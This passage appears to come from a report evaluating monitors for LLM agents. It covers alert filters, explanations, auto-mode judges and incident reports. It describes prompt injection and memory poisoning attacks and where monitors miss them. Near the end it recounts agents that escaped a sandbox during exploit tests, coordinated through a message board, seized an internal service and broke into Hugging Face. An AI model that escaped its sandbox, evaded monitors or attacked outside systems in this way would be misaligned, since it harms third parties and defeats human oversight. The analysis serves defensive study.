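The policy worked better behind a stronger detector. Canale's complete system caught 127 of 209 attacks in three simulated periods, and 102 of those reached the analysts whatever the model decided. Gemini 4 cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day without hiding any of the other 25 attacks from the analysts. It closed 109 alerts that showed attack events, but each attack still had at least one other alert open. In three further periods, simulated after Canale had finalized the design, it closed every alert for four attacks. The lack of losses in the first three periods was therefore partly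 luck, but the later losses were still far smaller than when the model could close any alert.

A filter trained on known attacks may dismiss new ones. Canale trained a small model on labelled alerts that left out ten types of attack. It wrongly closed 11% of the alerts about familiar types and 36% of those about the missing types. Reinforcement learning raised the error rate on the missing types to between 43% and 86% over six attempts. A second round of supervised training on the labelled alerts lowered it to 13%.

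The rewards may explain this. For the verdict, the model earned 1 point for closing a false alarm and nothing for sending it to a person. It lost 1 point for closing a real attack and earned half a point for sending it to a person. Closing an alert therefore earned more points on average whenever the probability of an attack was below 0.4. By the cost-minimising rule, this treats a miss as only 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm, a ratio security teams would not choose. Canale regards this explanation as a hypothesis and could not test it directly. Increasing the penalty for closing real attacks had mixed results.

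The confidence limit had no effect on these trained models because they stated a confidence of 0.9 for every answer. The detector's risk score was the only part of the policy that still kept attacks from being filtered out. Before tuning an LLM filter by its stated confidence, an operator should check that the confidence varies and that lower values go with more mistakes.

LLM filters also have to read text that an attacker may control, and such text can mislead them. In Canale's tests, the policy reduced this problem but did not remove it.

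### Several findings in one alert

Monitors often combine related findings into one alert so that people have less to read. If the travel planner's monitor groups everything suspicious that the Vendor agent writes in an hour, one alert might contain both the client's harmless "forget the previous hotel" and an attacker's payment request. A filter that can only keep or dismiss whole alerts can't remove the false alarm without also dismissing the threat.

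Sun and colleagues ran Burp Suite, a program that tests websites for security flaws, on 200 test cases, 87 of them real flaws. It reported 70 of the real flaws and 21 false ones. It grouped these 91 findings into about 30 alerts, and all 21 false findings were in about five alerts that also contained real flaws.

Six LLMs then filtered the alerts, using several sets of instructions. None removed more than nine of the 21 false findings. Among the settings that removed nine, the best kept 45 of the 70 real flaws and discarded the other 25. More cautious settings kept more real flaws but removed fewer false findings.

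Next, Sun and colleagues had one of the models, GLM-4, judge each finding separately. It removed ten false findings, only one more than the grouped filter, and the sample is small. It kept 48 real flaws, or 54 with more careful instructions, which is nine more than the grouped filter kept.

A second scanner, OWASP ZAP, grouped its findings differently, but 26 of its 27 false findings still appeared in groups with 4 to 19 real ones. By judging each finding separately, the filter removed 8 of the 27 false findings and kept 48 of the 55 real flaws.

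Sun and colleagues argue that judging findings one by one can only widen the choice of operating points, since the filter could always give every finding in a group the same verdict. This is true of the decisions available to the filter, but an LLM won't necessarily make better decisions when it judges findings separately. A single message may look harmless even when the whole conversation would reveal an attack. A filter for an LLM multi-agent system should probably see the full run and still give a verdict on each finding.

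Even with separate judgements and the better instructions, GLM-4 removed 16 real flaws from Burp Suite's results along with ten false findings. On a set with this many real flaws, the filter would be worthwhile only if a false alarm were at least 1.6 times as bad as a miss.

### Results by type of flaw

That average conceals large differences between types of flaw:

| Type of flaw | False findings removed | Real flaws kept |
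|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (tampering with database commands) | 10 of 12 | 5 of 18 |
| Cross-site scripting (running code in a visitor's browser) | 0 of 4 | 13 of 16 |
| Command injection | 0 of 4 | 18 of 18 |
| File inclusion | 0 of 1 | 18 of 18 |

The filter removed false findings only for SQL injection, where it also dismissed most of the real flaws. A database error can come from a real injection or from a harmless request that happens to contain a piece of SQL, and the two look alike in the website's reply. The filter removed no findings of other types, so an operator could have left it off for those.

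Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, found similar variation when LLMs filtered alerts about source code. They ran four scanners on the OWASP Benchmark, a set of small Java programs, some with a known flaw. Between them, the scanners flagged 1,303 of the 1,325 harmless programs (98.3%). LLM agents that could explore the code then re-examined the alerts. The best combination of agent framework and model, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, left false alarms on 6.3% of the harmless programs.

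It dismissed 98.4% of false alarms about command injection and 96.0% of those about weak random numbers. OpenHands, another framework using the same model, dismissed only 29.2% of false alarms about weak cryptography and 32.3% of those about insecure cookies. An agent can trace through the code whether a user's text can reach a system command, but whether an encryption method is too weak depends more on a policy, which the code may not contain.

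Xiong and Zhang labelled 50 alerts from real Java projects, 31 of them false, to see how many real flaws filtering would discard. The following counts for OpenHands with three models are derived from the published percentages. GPT-5's results cover only 48 of the alerts.

| Model | False alarms dismissed | Real flaws dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28 of 30 | 12 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21 of 31 | 2 of 19 |
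| DeepSeek Chat | 12 of 31 | 0 of 19 |

The filter using GPT-5 identified 93.3% of the false alarms in this test, the highest rate and the one highlighted in the paper's summary, but it also dismissed two-thirds of the real flaws. Changing the model shifted the balance between false alarms and missed flaws, much as changing a threshold would, but an operator can't choose the size of that shift in advance. The models tested date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

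As with an LLM judge, an operator would need to test the filter again after each update to the model behind it.

Fixed rules would avoid that problem, but there is less evidence for them. The 80% reduction given for the rule-based filter in Nautilus Compass, a monitor for LLM agents, is its author's estimate. Sun and colleagues measured a simple rule-based filter that used text patterns in place of the LLM. The patterns dismissed all 52 findings they covered, both real and false. Better rules might do well on narrow questions, such as whether the client has already approved an account number.

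### A filter or a higher threshold

An operator with too many false alarms could instead raise the detector's threshold, which requires no extra computation and adds no delay. For the travel planner, raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 would remove 15 false alarms and lose six threats, or 2.5 false alarms removed per lost threat. The hypothetical filter at the start of this section removed four false alarms per lost threat, so it would be the better choice if a miss were between 2.5 and four times as bad as a false alarm.

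A filter can do better than a higher threshold, which dismisses the alerts with the lowest scores, only if it has information that the score leaves out. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the filter removed 7 of the 21 false findings when it saw only the scanner's stored replies, and 10 when it sent each suspicious request to the website again and read the new reply. Xiong and Zhang tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 50 alerts from recent C and C++ projects. In a single reading, it identified 8 of 22 false alarms. When it could search the project over several steps, it identified 21 and wrongly dismissed 1 of 28 real flaws. Most of the gain came from looking at other files and working in several steps.

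Solomon and colleagues compare the detector with and without the filter at the same threshold, so these results don't show what a higher threshold would have achieved. If the combined detector had dropped alerts at random until its FPR was 0.100, recall would have fallen to 0.27, compared with 0.676 with the filter. A higher threshold would presumably do better than random dropping, but the averages don't show how much better. The filter's advantage is clearest for memory poisoning, where a higher threshold would probably have removed true and false alerts in similar proportions.

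Canale comes closest to directly comparing a stricter threshold with a filter, but it tested them on different simulated periods. One detector found 62% of attacks with 30 false alarms a day. A threshold that allowed at most ten false alarms a day lowered the detection rate to 49%, keeping about 79% of the detections. In the separate filter test, flash-lite with limited authority reduced false alarms to 7.3 a day and kept 72% of the detections. These results are too close, and the conditions too different, to favour either method.

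With Canale's better detector, raising the threshold alone removed most false alarms and lost few detections. The detector found 71% of attacks with 19 false alarms a day, 71% with at most ten, and 65% with at most one. Canale chose these thresholds using the test answers. When Canale instead fixed thresholds in advance for a limit of ten false alarms a day, recall hardly changed, but two to four of the seven test periods exceeded that limit. The periods used to test Gemini 4 also contained more harmless changes, such as a reorganisation, which could make a high threshold less effective there. Even so, the results suggest trying a higher threshold before paying for an LLM.

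It may also make sense to combine the two methods by lowering the detector's threshold and using the filter to remove the extra false alarms, since a filter can't recover what the detector misses. *LumiMAS* gives some support to this idea, although it compares different detectors instead of different thresholds. On the CrewAI tests, the detector that used only execution data was more sensitive than the combined one, with an average recall of 0.846 and an FPR of 0.389. Adding the filter reduced its recall to 0.750 and its FPR to 0.123. The combined detector without a filter had nearly the same recall, 0.763, but more than twice the FPR, at 0.279.

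A lower threshold sends more alerts to the filter, which makes it more expensive to run. The filter may also pass a different share of these extra alerts because they look less suspicious. An operator can compare the options on one set of labelled runs that includes some without an alert. For each threshold, with and without the filter, the operator only needs to count the threats caught and the false alarms left, then weight the counts by how rare threats are in the deployment.

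## Tests of explanations, with automatic scores and with people

Alerts that pass the threshold and the filter go to a person or to a program that responds automatically. The explanation layer attaches a type, an origin and a written reason to each alert. Any of the three can be wrong while the others are right, and each kind of error has different consequences.

For the poisoned hotel guide, identifying the correct type of problem mainly keeps the operator from responding the wrong way. An operator who reads "indirect prompt injection" will block the web page, while one who reads "hallucination" may ask the Research agent to search again, and it will open the same page.

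An explanation that names the right agent mainly saves the operator time. The operator can go straight to what the Research agent read before it first mentioned prepayment, instead of searching the whole log while the transfer is pending. But naming the wrong agent may be worse than naming none. If the operator quarantines the Vendor agent by mistake, the Research agent can still pass the same false fact to whichever agent makes the next booking.

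The written reason helps the operator most in deciding whether the alert is real. Hotels do sometimes ask for prepayment, so a tired operator could easily dismiss this alert. A reason that quotes the hidden line from the hotel guide would make that mistake much less likely.

### Attacks labelled as hallucinations

Solomon and colleagues tested their classification agent on 800 logs, 100 benign and 100 from each of seven types of failure. The agent chose from six labels, because the three types of direct prompt injection shared one. It recognised 95% of the benign logs and 78% of the bias cases, but it misclassified most of the hallucinations, indirect injections and poisoned databases. It also tended to label attacks as hallucinations.

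Solomon and colleagues suggest that this happens because an attack can make an agent's output stop matching its input, which looks like a hallucination. The classifier's instructions probably add to the confusion, because they describe hallucination by its symptoms, such as invented details or contradicted facts, but define attacks largely by how the harmful material got in. An agent that repeats a false claim from a poisoned database shows the symptoms of hallucination. To label the run correctly, the classifier has to trace the claim to the database and recognise that it is false.

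None of these mistakes causes an alert to be dismissed, but they matter once someone acts on the label. Memory poisoning is the worst case, because an operator who takes it for a one-off hallucination will leave the false information in the database, where later runs will read it.

The label "hallucination" may also carry little information. If the classifier gave it to 40% of real hallucinations and 40% of attacks (invented figures), the label would not help an operator tell the two apart. Most runs with the label might still be hallucinations, but only because hallucinations are more common than attacks. Until a classifier does better, an operator should probably take "hallucination" to mean "hallucination or attack" and check what the agents read before rerunning anything.

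Solomon and colleagues also tried letting the classifier write its own labels, so it could describe failures outside the fixed list. People who read the labels found them relevant but inconsistent. The classifier labeled one bias case "Inconsistent Context Interpretation" and a similar one "Contextual Ambiguity Anomaly". An operator could understand either label, but a program that counts alerts by type or chooses a response would treat them as different problems.

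### Categories for single messages

Gosmar and Dahl found a similar gap between detecting an attack and classifying it. Gemma 4 flagged 44 of the 50 identity attacks, in which a sender poses as someone else, but put only eight in the right category. It labelled nine as data leaks and most of the others as prompt injections.

Gosmar and Dahl warn against using such labels to choose between quarantining an agent and revoking its credentials. If an attacker has stolen the Vendor agent's credentials, quarantining the agent stops its messages in this conversation, but the attacker can still use the credentials elsewhere.

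The labelling score is macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for the six categories (five kinds of attack and benign). The 50 identity attacks therefore count as much as the 500 benign messages. Gemma 4 scored 0.718, Qwen3 0.481 and the text patterns 0.283. Missed attacks also lower the score, so Qwen3's result partly reflects the many attacks it didn't flag at the default thresholds.

Gemma 4's labels were much more accurate for some categories than others, which its average F1 doesn't show. It labelled eight of 50 identity attacks correctly, so its F1 for that category can't be higher than 0.28, and the other five categories must average at least 0.81. After measuring each category separately, an operator could reasonably let some labels trigger an automatic response and send the rest to a person.

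The messages contained enough information to label them more accurately. Two people categorised a sample of 100 messages using written guidelines, without seeing the intended labels. They agreed with each other on 92 messages. One matched the intended labels on 93 and the other on 99. Four of their eight disagreements were about whether a message was a data leak or an identity attack, and three were about whether it was a prompt injection or harmless. At most one could have involved Gemma 4's main mistake, which was labelling identity attacks as prompt injections. Clearer definitions in the model's instructions might prevent much of this confusion.

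### Finding the agent where the trouble began

The second LLM agent in Solomon and colleagues' system uses the log and the classifier's analysis to find where a failure began, and outputs the number of the agent responsible. Its instructions include a warning not to choose agent 1 automatically.

Solomon and colleagues compared its accuracy with that of two LLM-based judges, which examine each agent's input and output separately and so also indicate which agent is at fault. They published the accuracies as a bar chart without printed values, so only the comparison is clear:

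| Failure | Root-cause agent compared with the judges |
|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | Better |
| Indirect prompt injection | Better |
| Memory poisoning | Better |
| Hallucination | Slightly worse |
| Bias | Slightly worse |

The results were similar when the monitored agents ran on o3-mini.

In the application built to produce hallucinations, one agent answers a question from a short passage, a second checks the answer against the passage, and a third tries to guess the original question. If the first agent invents an answer, a judge can detect the mistake by comparing that agent's input with its output. In the travel planner, the Vendor agent receives a request to pay and prepares a payment, so its input and output match, and someone has to follow the request back through the log to find the problem.

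It also explains how the second agent can find the right origin after the classifier has chosen the wrong type. If the classifier labels the prepayment claim a hallucination, the second agent will look for the agent that first made the claim, which is still the Research agent.

Root-cause accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how easy the right answer is to guess. The applications had three or five agents, so a random guess would be right 33% or 20% of the time. If an attack always entered through the same agent, a method that always blamed that agent would score 100% without tracing the attack. Researchers can test for this by introducing the same attack through different agents in different runs.

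Identifying the right agent also does not always tell an operator what to fix. The score depends on an agent's number, but when a memory is poisoned, the source is the database. An operator who restarts the correctly identified agent will see the failure again unless the written reason also mentions the database.

Finding the cause is likely to be harder in larger systems. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) tested an existing LLM agent, the OpenRCA baseline, on failures in telecom, banking and online-market services. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the five models they ran, with fully correct answers for 12.5% of failures overall, 19.9% in banking and 6.1% in the market service. These answers had to include details such as the reason for the failure (a memory leak, for example), so the task was much harder than choosing one of three agents. The models are also no longer the newest. But Kim and colleagues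 describe how a fault in one component causes symptoms in others, and that difficulty also applies to agents that pass messages to each other.

### Scoring the written reason

Solomon and colleagues used a rule-based program to score the explanations out of 10. An explanation could earn up to four points for identifying the pattern behind the alert, three for its evidence, and three for completeness. Three experts then used a similar rubric to rate a subset of the explanations for each type of failure.

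| Failure | Automatic score | Experts' score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 7.8 | 7.3 |
| Hallucination | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| Memory poisoning | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| Bias | 6.9 | 7.6 |
| Overall | 7.5 | 7.3 |

The program may not be a good substitute for the experts. Their overall scores are close, but their rankings are nearly reversed. The program scored direct injection highest and bias lowest, while the experts did the opposite.

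Two-thirds of the gap on direct injection comes from the points for identifying the pattern, for which the program gave an average of 3.5 out of 4 and the experts gave 2.7. Perhaps the program gave points for expected words that didn't help the experts understand what had happened. Solomon and colleagues write that the experts found these explanations the hardest to interpret.

The experts' scores differ by only 0.7 points from the lowest type to the highest, so their ranking deserves caution. Still, a team that chose between two versions of the explanation layer by the automatic score could easily pick the one that experts find less useful.

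Wrong explanations can also score well on the rubric. The points for completeness depend on whether the explanation includes a type and an origin, but neither has to be correct. Suppose an explanation of the hotel attack blames the Vendor agent for a hallucination, quotes the payment message as evidence and describes a plausible chain of events. It could score zero for the pattern but full marks for evidence and completeness, a total of 6 out of 10. The average of 7.5 is therefore weaker evidence that the explanations are correct.

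The scores are also hard to reconcile with the classifier's results. The classifier mislabelled most indirect injections, yet explanations of indirect injections averaged 3.4 out of 4 for identifying the pattern. An explanation may describe the deceptive links correctly and still call the failure a hallucination. Or the explanations chosen for scoring may have come mostly from runs that the classifier had labelled correctly. Publishing separate scores for explanations with right and wrong labels would settle this.

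### What the experts already knew

The experts saw part of the log, the explanation and the correct type of failure, so their ratings measure how well an explanation fits an answer they already had. An operator doesn't have that answer and has to decide whether there was an attack at all.

Suppose an explanation reads, "The Research agent introduced an unusual prepayment requirement, and the Vendor agent acted on it." An expert who knows that the run contained an injection will find this accurate. But it would be just as accurate if the hotel really required prepayment, so it doesn't help an operator tell an injection from a real requirement.

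Solomon and colleagues call their test "application-grounded", a term that usually refers to experts doing a real task with the help of explanations. In this test, the experts graded the explanations but didn't use them to make decisions. The grades support the claim that the explanations are mostly coherent and relevant, but the test didn't measure whether using them makes anyone more accurate or faster.

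The check on Gosmar and Dahl's labels comes closer to an operator's decision, although its purpose was different. The two annotators judged whether messages were attacks without seeing an answer, alert or explanation, and they almost always agreed with the intended verdict. For messages like these, an explanation could hardly make a careful reader more accurate, but it might save time.

Operators work under much worse conditions than the annotators did. They may have hundreds of alerts to read, and a single alert can cover a long log. The sample contained 85 attacks and only 15 benign messages, and 15 is far too few to estimate how often people would pursue false alarms.

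### Explanations of false alarms

The published explanation scores cover only real failures, but most of the explanations an operator reads may concern false alarms. In the earlier example, where ten of 10,000 daily runs are compromised, about seven true alerts and 999 false alarms pass the filter, so more than 99% of the explanations would describe a failure that never happened.

A false alarm gets past the filter because an LLM has misclassified a harmless run as a failure. The same LLM agent then has to justify its choice of type, and the second agent has to identify a culprit and a chain of events. The resulting explanation may read as well as one for a real attack.

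How much explanations help depends on how differently operators respond to those of true alerts and those of false alarms. Suppose operators find 90% of the explanations of true alerts convincing, and 30% of those of false alarms. If they pursue only the alerts with convincing explanations, they will pursue about six true alerts and 300 false alarms, which raises precision from 0.67% to about 2%. But if they find 90% of both kinds convincing, precision stays at 0.67%, however well written the explanations are.

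Missed threats come with explanations too. Solomon and colleagues instruct their classifier to explain why the behaviour looks normal whenever it labels a run benign. A reviewer who checks a sample of dismissed alerts would read an argument for each dismissal, which could make wrong dismissals harder to notice. It would be safer for the reviewer to read the log before the explanation.

Evidence that a reader can check quickly should help more than a fluent argument. Gosmar and Dahl describe a fact-checking component of this kind, although they didn't test it. If an agent claims that the Eiffel Tower is 500 metres tall, the alert records the correct height, 324 metres, and the source, which an operator can confirm in seconds. For the travel planner, developers could require the layer to quote the suspicious text and give its location, and a simple program could confirm that the quotation is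 in the log. This check would expose an explanation based on invented evidence, but it wouldn't prove that the text was malicious.

### An experiment with operators

To find out whether explanations help, researchers would have to measure operators' decisions. Operators would receive true and false alerts from a working detector and decide whether to dismiss or pursue each one. A random half of the alerts would include only the log and the suspicion score, and the other half would also include an explanation. Other versions of the test could add only the type or only the agent, to find out which part of the explanation makes the difference.

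The main results would be the number of threats wrongly dismissed, the number of false alarms pursued and the minutes spent. Here are invented results for 1,000 alerts in each condition, of which 20 are real:

| | Threats dismissed | False alarms pursued | Minutes spent reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | 4 of 20 | 98 of 980 | 5,000 |
| Log and explanation | 5 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 3,000 |

In this example, the explanations raise the share of correct decisions from 89.8% to 94.6%, although operators miss one more threat. Operators also spend 2,000 fewer minutes reading, and if pursuing a false alarm takes 30 minutes, they save another 1,470 minutes. At a dollar a minute, the rate used in the earlier estimate of $5 per false alarm, the total saving is $3,470. The explanations would be worth having if the additional missed threat costs less than that.

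The experiment would have to include some wrong explanations to measure over-reliance, which means following advice even when it is mistaken. These should be errors that the layer really produces, such as an attack labelled as a hallucination or a convincing story about a false alarm. Researchers could then compare operators' error rates after reading a wrong explanation and after reading only the log. They should also record which response each operator chooses, because an operator may correctly pursue an alert and then quarantine the wrong agent.

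Tests also need a realistic share of real alerts. If half of the alerts are real, operators have reason to read each one carefully. In the 10,000-run example, only about one in 149 is real, and operators may learn that dismissing an alert is nearly always right. Explanations could work quite differently in the two situations. When real alerts are rare, explanations might keep a bored operator attentive or give that operator an excuse to stop reading the log.

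A realistic experiment would take a lot of operators' time. Suppose explanations cut the share of real threats that operators wrongly dismiss from 20% to 10%. Researchers would need about 200 real threats in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, assuming independent decisions. With one real alert in 149, operators would also have to read almost 30,000 false alarms per condition. At five minutes per alert, each condition would take about 2,500 hours, or about 170 hours if one alert in ten were real.

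One compromise is to run the experiment with threats more common than they are in practice, at rates such as one real alert in two, in ten and in 50, and see whether the effect of explanations changes as threats become rarer. Another is to add staged attacks to the alerts operators already handle, since they have to read the false alarms anyway. In the 10,000-run example, seven staged alerts a day would provide the 400 threats needed across both conditions in about two months. They would also double the number of threats operators see, which might itself make operators more attentive.

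The same experiment could measure alert fatigue, the decline in attention as alerts pile up, which Axelsson could only estimate from other industries. Researchers could show the same alerts to some operators early in a shift and to others late. If operators dismissed more threats late in the shift, and explanations reduced the difference, the explanations would be helping with fatigue. If operators read faster but still missed as many threats, the explanations would only be saving time.

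## Reports from deployed systems and from incidents

A few developers have published figures on monitors that watch agents doing real work. The most detailed come from Anthropic, and concern its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, Claude Code asked the user before running a command or changing a file on their computer. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and that people tend to stop paying close attention to them over time. In auto mode, a monitor makes most of these decisions instead.

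### What auto mode checks

The monitor checks one action at a time, before the agent carries it out. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, skip the check. Edits inside the user's project, which the user can review later, also skip it. An LLM judge checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and attempts to start subagents, which are agents that take over part of the job.

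The judge works in two stages. In the first, it answers only yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If its answer is to block, it reads the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. The second stage can therefore filter out false alarms from the first, although it gets no new evidence.

The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. This prevents the agent's explanations from swaying the judge and keeps text planted on a web page out of the judge's input. But the judge also has no record of where a value came from. In the travel planner, its input would include a transfer to an account the client never mentioned, with nothing to show whether the account number came from the hotel or an attacker.

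When Claude Code blocks an action, it usually gives the agent a reason and the agent looks for a safer way to do the job, without involving a person. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user, or ends the session if no user is present. A false alarm therefore typically leads to one retry, which is much less disruptive than halting the work.

Subagents go through the same checks, plus two more. A subagent's monitor treats the main agent's instruction as if a user had written it, so every task looks authorised. The judge therefore also checks the task when the main agent hands it over, while it can still compare the task with the user's request. When the subagent finishes, the judge reads its full history of actions in case something hijacked it during the task. If the judge finds a problem at this stage, it only attaches a warning to the result.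 Anthropic gives no separate error rates for these two checks, although they are the closest to monitoring a multi-agent system.

### Error rates in use

Anthropic tested the judge on three sets of actions:

| Actions | Number | Error rate | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real actions from employees' sessions | 10,000 | FPR | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | False-negative rate | 6.6% | 17% |
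| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | False-negative rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

On 10,000 harmless actions, the second stage would reduce blocks from 850 to 40. It passes about 5% of false alarms and, judging by the 52 real cases, 89% of true alerts. The filter in *LumiMAS* also passed 89% of true alerts, but it passed 36% of false alarms.

The 17% miss rate represents about nine misses and has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as approved by the user. For instance, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code), and the agent might then overwrite the code's history. Anthropic tried rewording the judge's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

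If errors are independent, a false-positive rate of 0.4% per action means that 33% of harmless sessions with 100 checked actions would contain at least one false block. Three false blocks in a row would almost never happen under that assumption, so few false alarms should reach the user. However, the errors may not be independent, because an agent that has just been refused may well try something similar, and the judge may refuse that too.

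Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that one customer's team found a refusal in about 10% of its session transcripts since mid-May 2026. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the monitor is useful, but it could equally be evidence of false alarms. With a false-positive rate of 0.4% per action, about 10% of sessions with 26 checked actions each would include a refusal even if there were no threats.

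Calculating what share of blocks are correct requires the base rate of dangerous actions, which Anthropic doesn't publish. If one in 1,000 checked actions were dangerous, about 17% of blocks would be correct. If one in 10,000 were dangerous, 2% would be.

### Why misses stay hidden

Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. The judge blocks eight of them, along with 40 harmless ones. Someone could read all 48 blocked actions in an afternoon and count the false alarms accurately. The two misses are among the 9,952 actions that the judge allowed, and nobody will look for them unless a file disappears or another company complains.

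Auditing a random sample of the allowed actions gives an unbiased estimate of the number of misses if the auditor makes no mistakes, but the estimate is very imprecise. An audit of 500 allowed actions would have about a 90% chance of finding neither of the two misses. If it found none, up to 0.6% of the allowed actions could still be dangerous at 95% confidence, which would mean about 60 misses and a recall of 12% instead of 80%.

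An auditor could find more missed threats per hour by reading the allowed actions with the highest suspicion scores, but would overlook threats that received low scores.

Human reviewers also miss threats. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work and approved or refused the agent's requests. Partway through, each tester saw one clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked it in 937 of the 1,053 cases (89%). The testers' refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in the session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with alert fatigue.

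These testers didn't know what the study was measuring and weren't working on their own projects, so an auditor told to look for danger would presumably do better. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, and Anthropic gives no false positive rate to go with the 89%.

### Planted attacks

Planting test cases makes recall easy to measure, because the tester knows how many threats there are. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the judge, mainly by giving it more information about the code and where it was stored. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the new judge caught about half of those the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught.

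Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for real traffic, since Apollo built the attacks to find the judge's weaknesses. The rate for real traffic may not be lower, though. In the earlier tests, the judge missed 17% of the real oversteps and 5.7% of the synthetic data leaks. A low miss rate on one kind of threat therefore doesn't imply a low miss rate on the other. The gap doesn't measure the bias of planted cases, because the two sets contain different kinds of threat. Anthropic doesn't report whether the improved judge raises more false alarms.

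Planted attacks can also be too weak to test the monitor. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Without auto mode, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%. If three models each faced all 720 attempts, that is two successes in 2,160 attempts. The models resisted nearly every attack on their own, so we can't learn much from this test about what the monitor added.

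### Cases that come to light later

Developers can also collect failures that someone happens to notice. Anthropic's 52 real cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set omits oversteps that nobody noticed. The judge may well miss those too, in which case the true miss rate is above 17%.

Anthropic's review of customers' sessions similarly leaves out any harmful session that a safety pipeline didn't flag. The pipeline flagged the reviewed sessions in May and June 2026, and a model then graded the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Users choose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions.

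Lists of public incidents can establish that a kind of failure happens, but they can't be used to calculate a monitor's recall. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Nobody knows how many similar cases went unnoticed, or how many harmless runs there were for each documented case.

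### A monitor that reads the whole session

OpenAI has published less than Anthropic about how well its monitors perform. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work by itself for long periods. During limited internal use, the model took sequences of steps that each looked acceptable but led to results nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access and added a monitor that reads the session as it develops instead of judging each action separately.

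When the monitor flags the model for possibly getting around a restriction, it pauses the session and alerts the user, who can let the work continue if the alert is false. The user knows the task better than any security team would, but also wants it finished and so may be tempted to dismiss the alert.

OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. With the new safeguards, it caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be low-severity. The post gives no sample size, recall, false positive rate or number of alerts. OpenAI writes that the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions, so there were evidently false alarms.

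Replays cover only known failures. The model may also behave differently when replayed, as OpenAI notes, so a replay without an alert might contain nothing to detect. The post doesn't explain whether the monitor also follows subagents, which matters because in one missed case the model started a nested coding session with a risky setting it didn't need.

In the post, dated July 20, 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had observed no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access to the model several weeks earlier. The same day, its security team found evidence that agents in a separate set of tests had taken part in an attack on another company.

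### The attack on Hugging Face

The tests used ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into software. OpenAI ran the tests with reduced safeguards to measure what its models could do. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they found ways to leave each other messages and reach outside services. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

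METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents on the message board exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents had in effect formed a multi-agent system that nobody had designed, so nobody had set up a monitor to watch them as a group.

OpenAI gives the following sequence in its technical report on the incident. Times are in UTC.

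| Date | What someone noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team inside OpenAI saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July 5 alert did not know what this meant |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert about scanning of the internal network | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
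| July 5 | An alert followed the failure of an internal software service | Responders found that agents had taken control of the service and rebuilt it; tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| July 19, 12:03 | A security tool raised an alert about unusual use of internal accounts | Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 |
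| July 20 | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI connected the two incidents and informed Hugging Face |

The alert on June 27 was correct, and it came two weeks before the attack. The responders also found the right origin, including the message board. This would count as a true positive with a good explanation in a table of detections, yet the run continued. A more sensitive threshold wouldn't have helped, because the monitor had already raised the alert. Agents whose task is to break into software produce a lot of behaviour that looks like an attack, which may be why the staff saw no need to stop them.

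Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

OpenAI's account does not include any alert during the attack. The company had monitors that read its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. These monitors covered many of its main training runs and a "significant majority" of its internal use of coding agents, but they did not run on these tests, so changing their alert thresholds would not have caught the attack.

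Hugging Face noticed the attack first. It caught and contained it before knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

The agents first obtained internal data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on July 11. OpenAI's next alert came eight days and seven hours later. It concerned the agents' activity in OpenAI's own systems, so it would not have come if the agents had stopped after the attack on Hugging Face.

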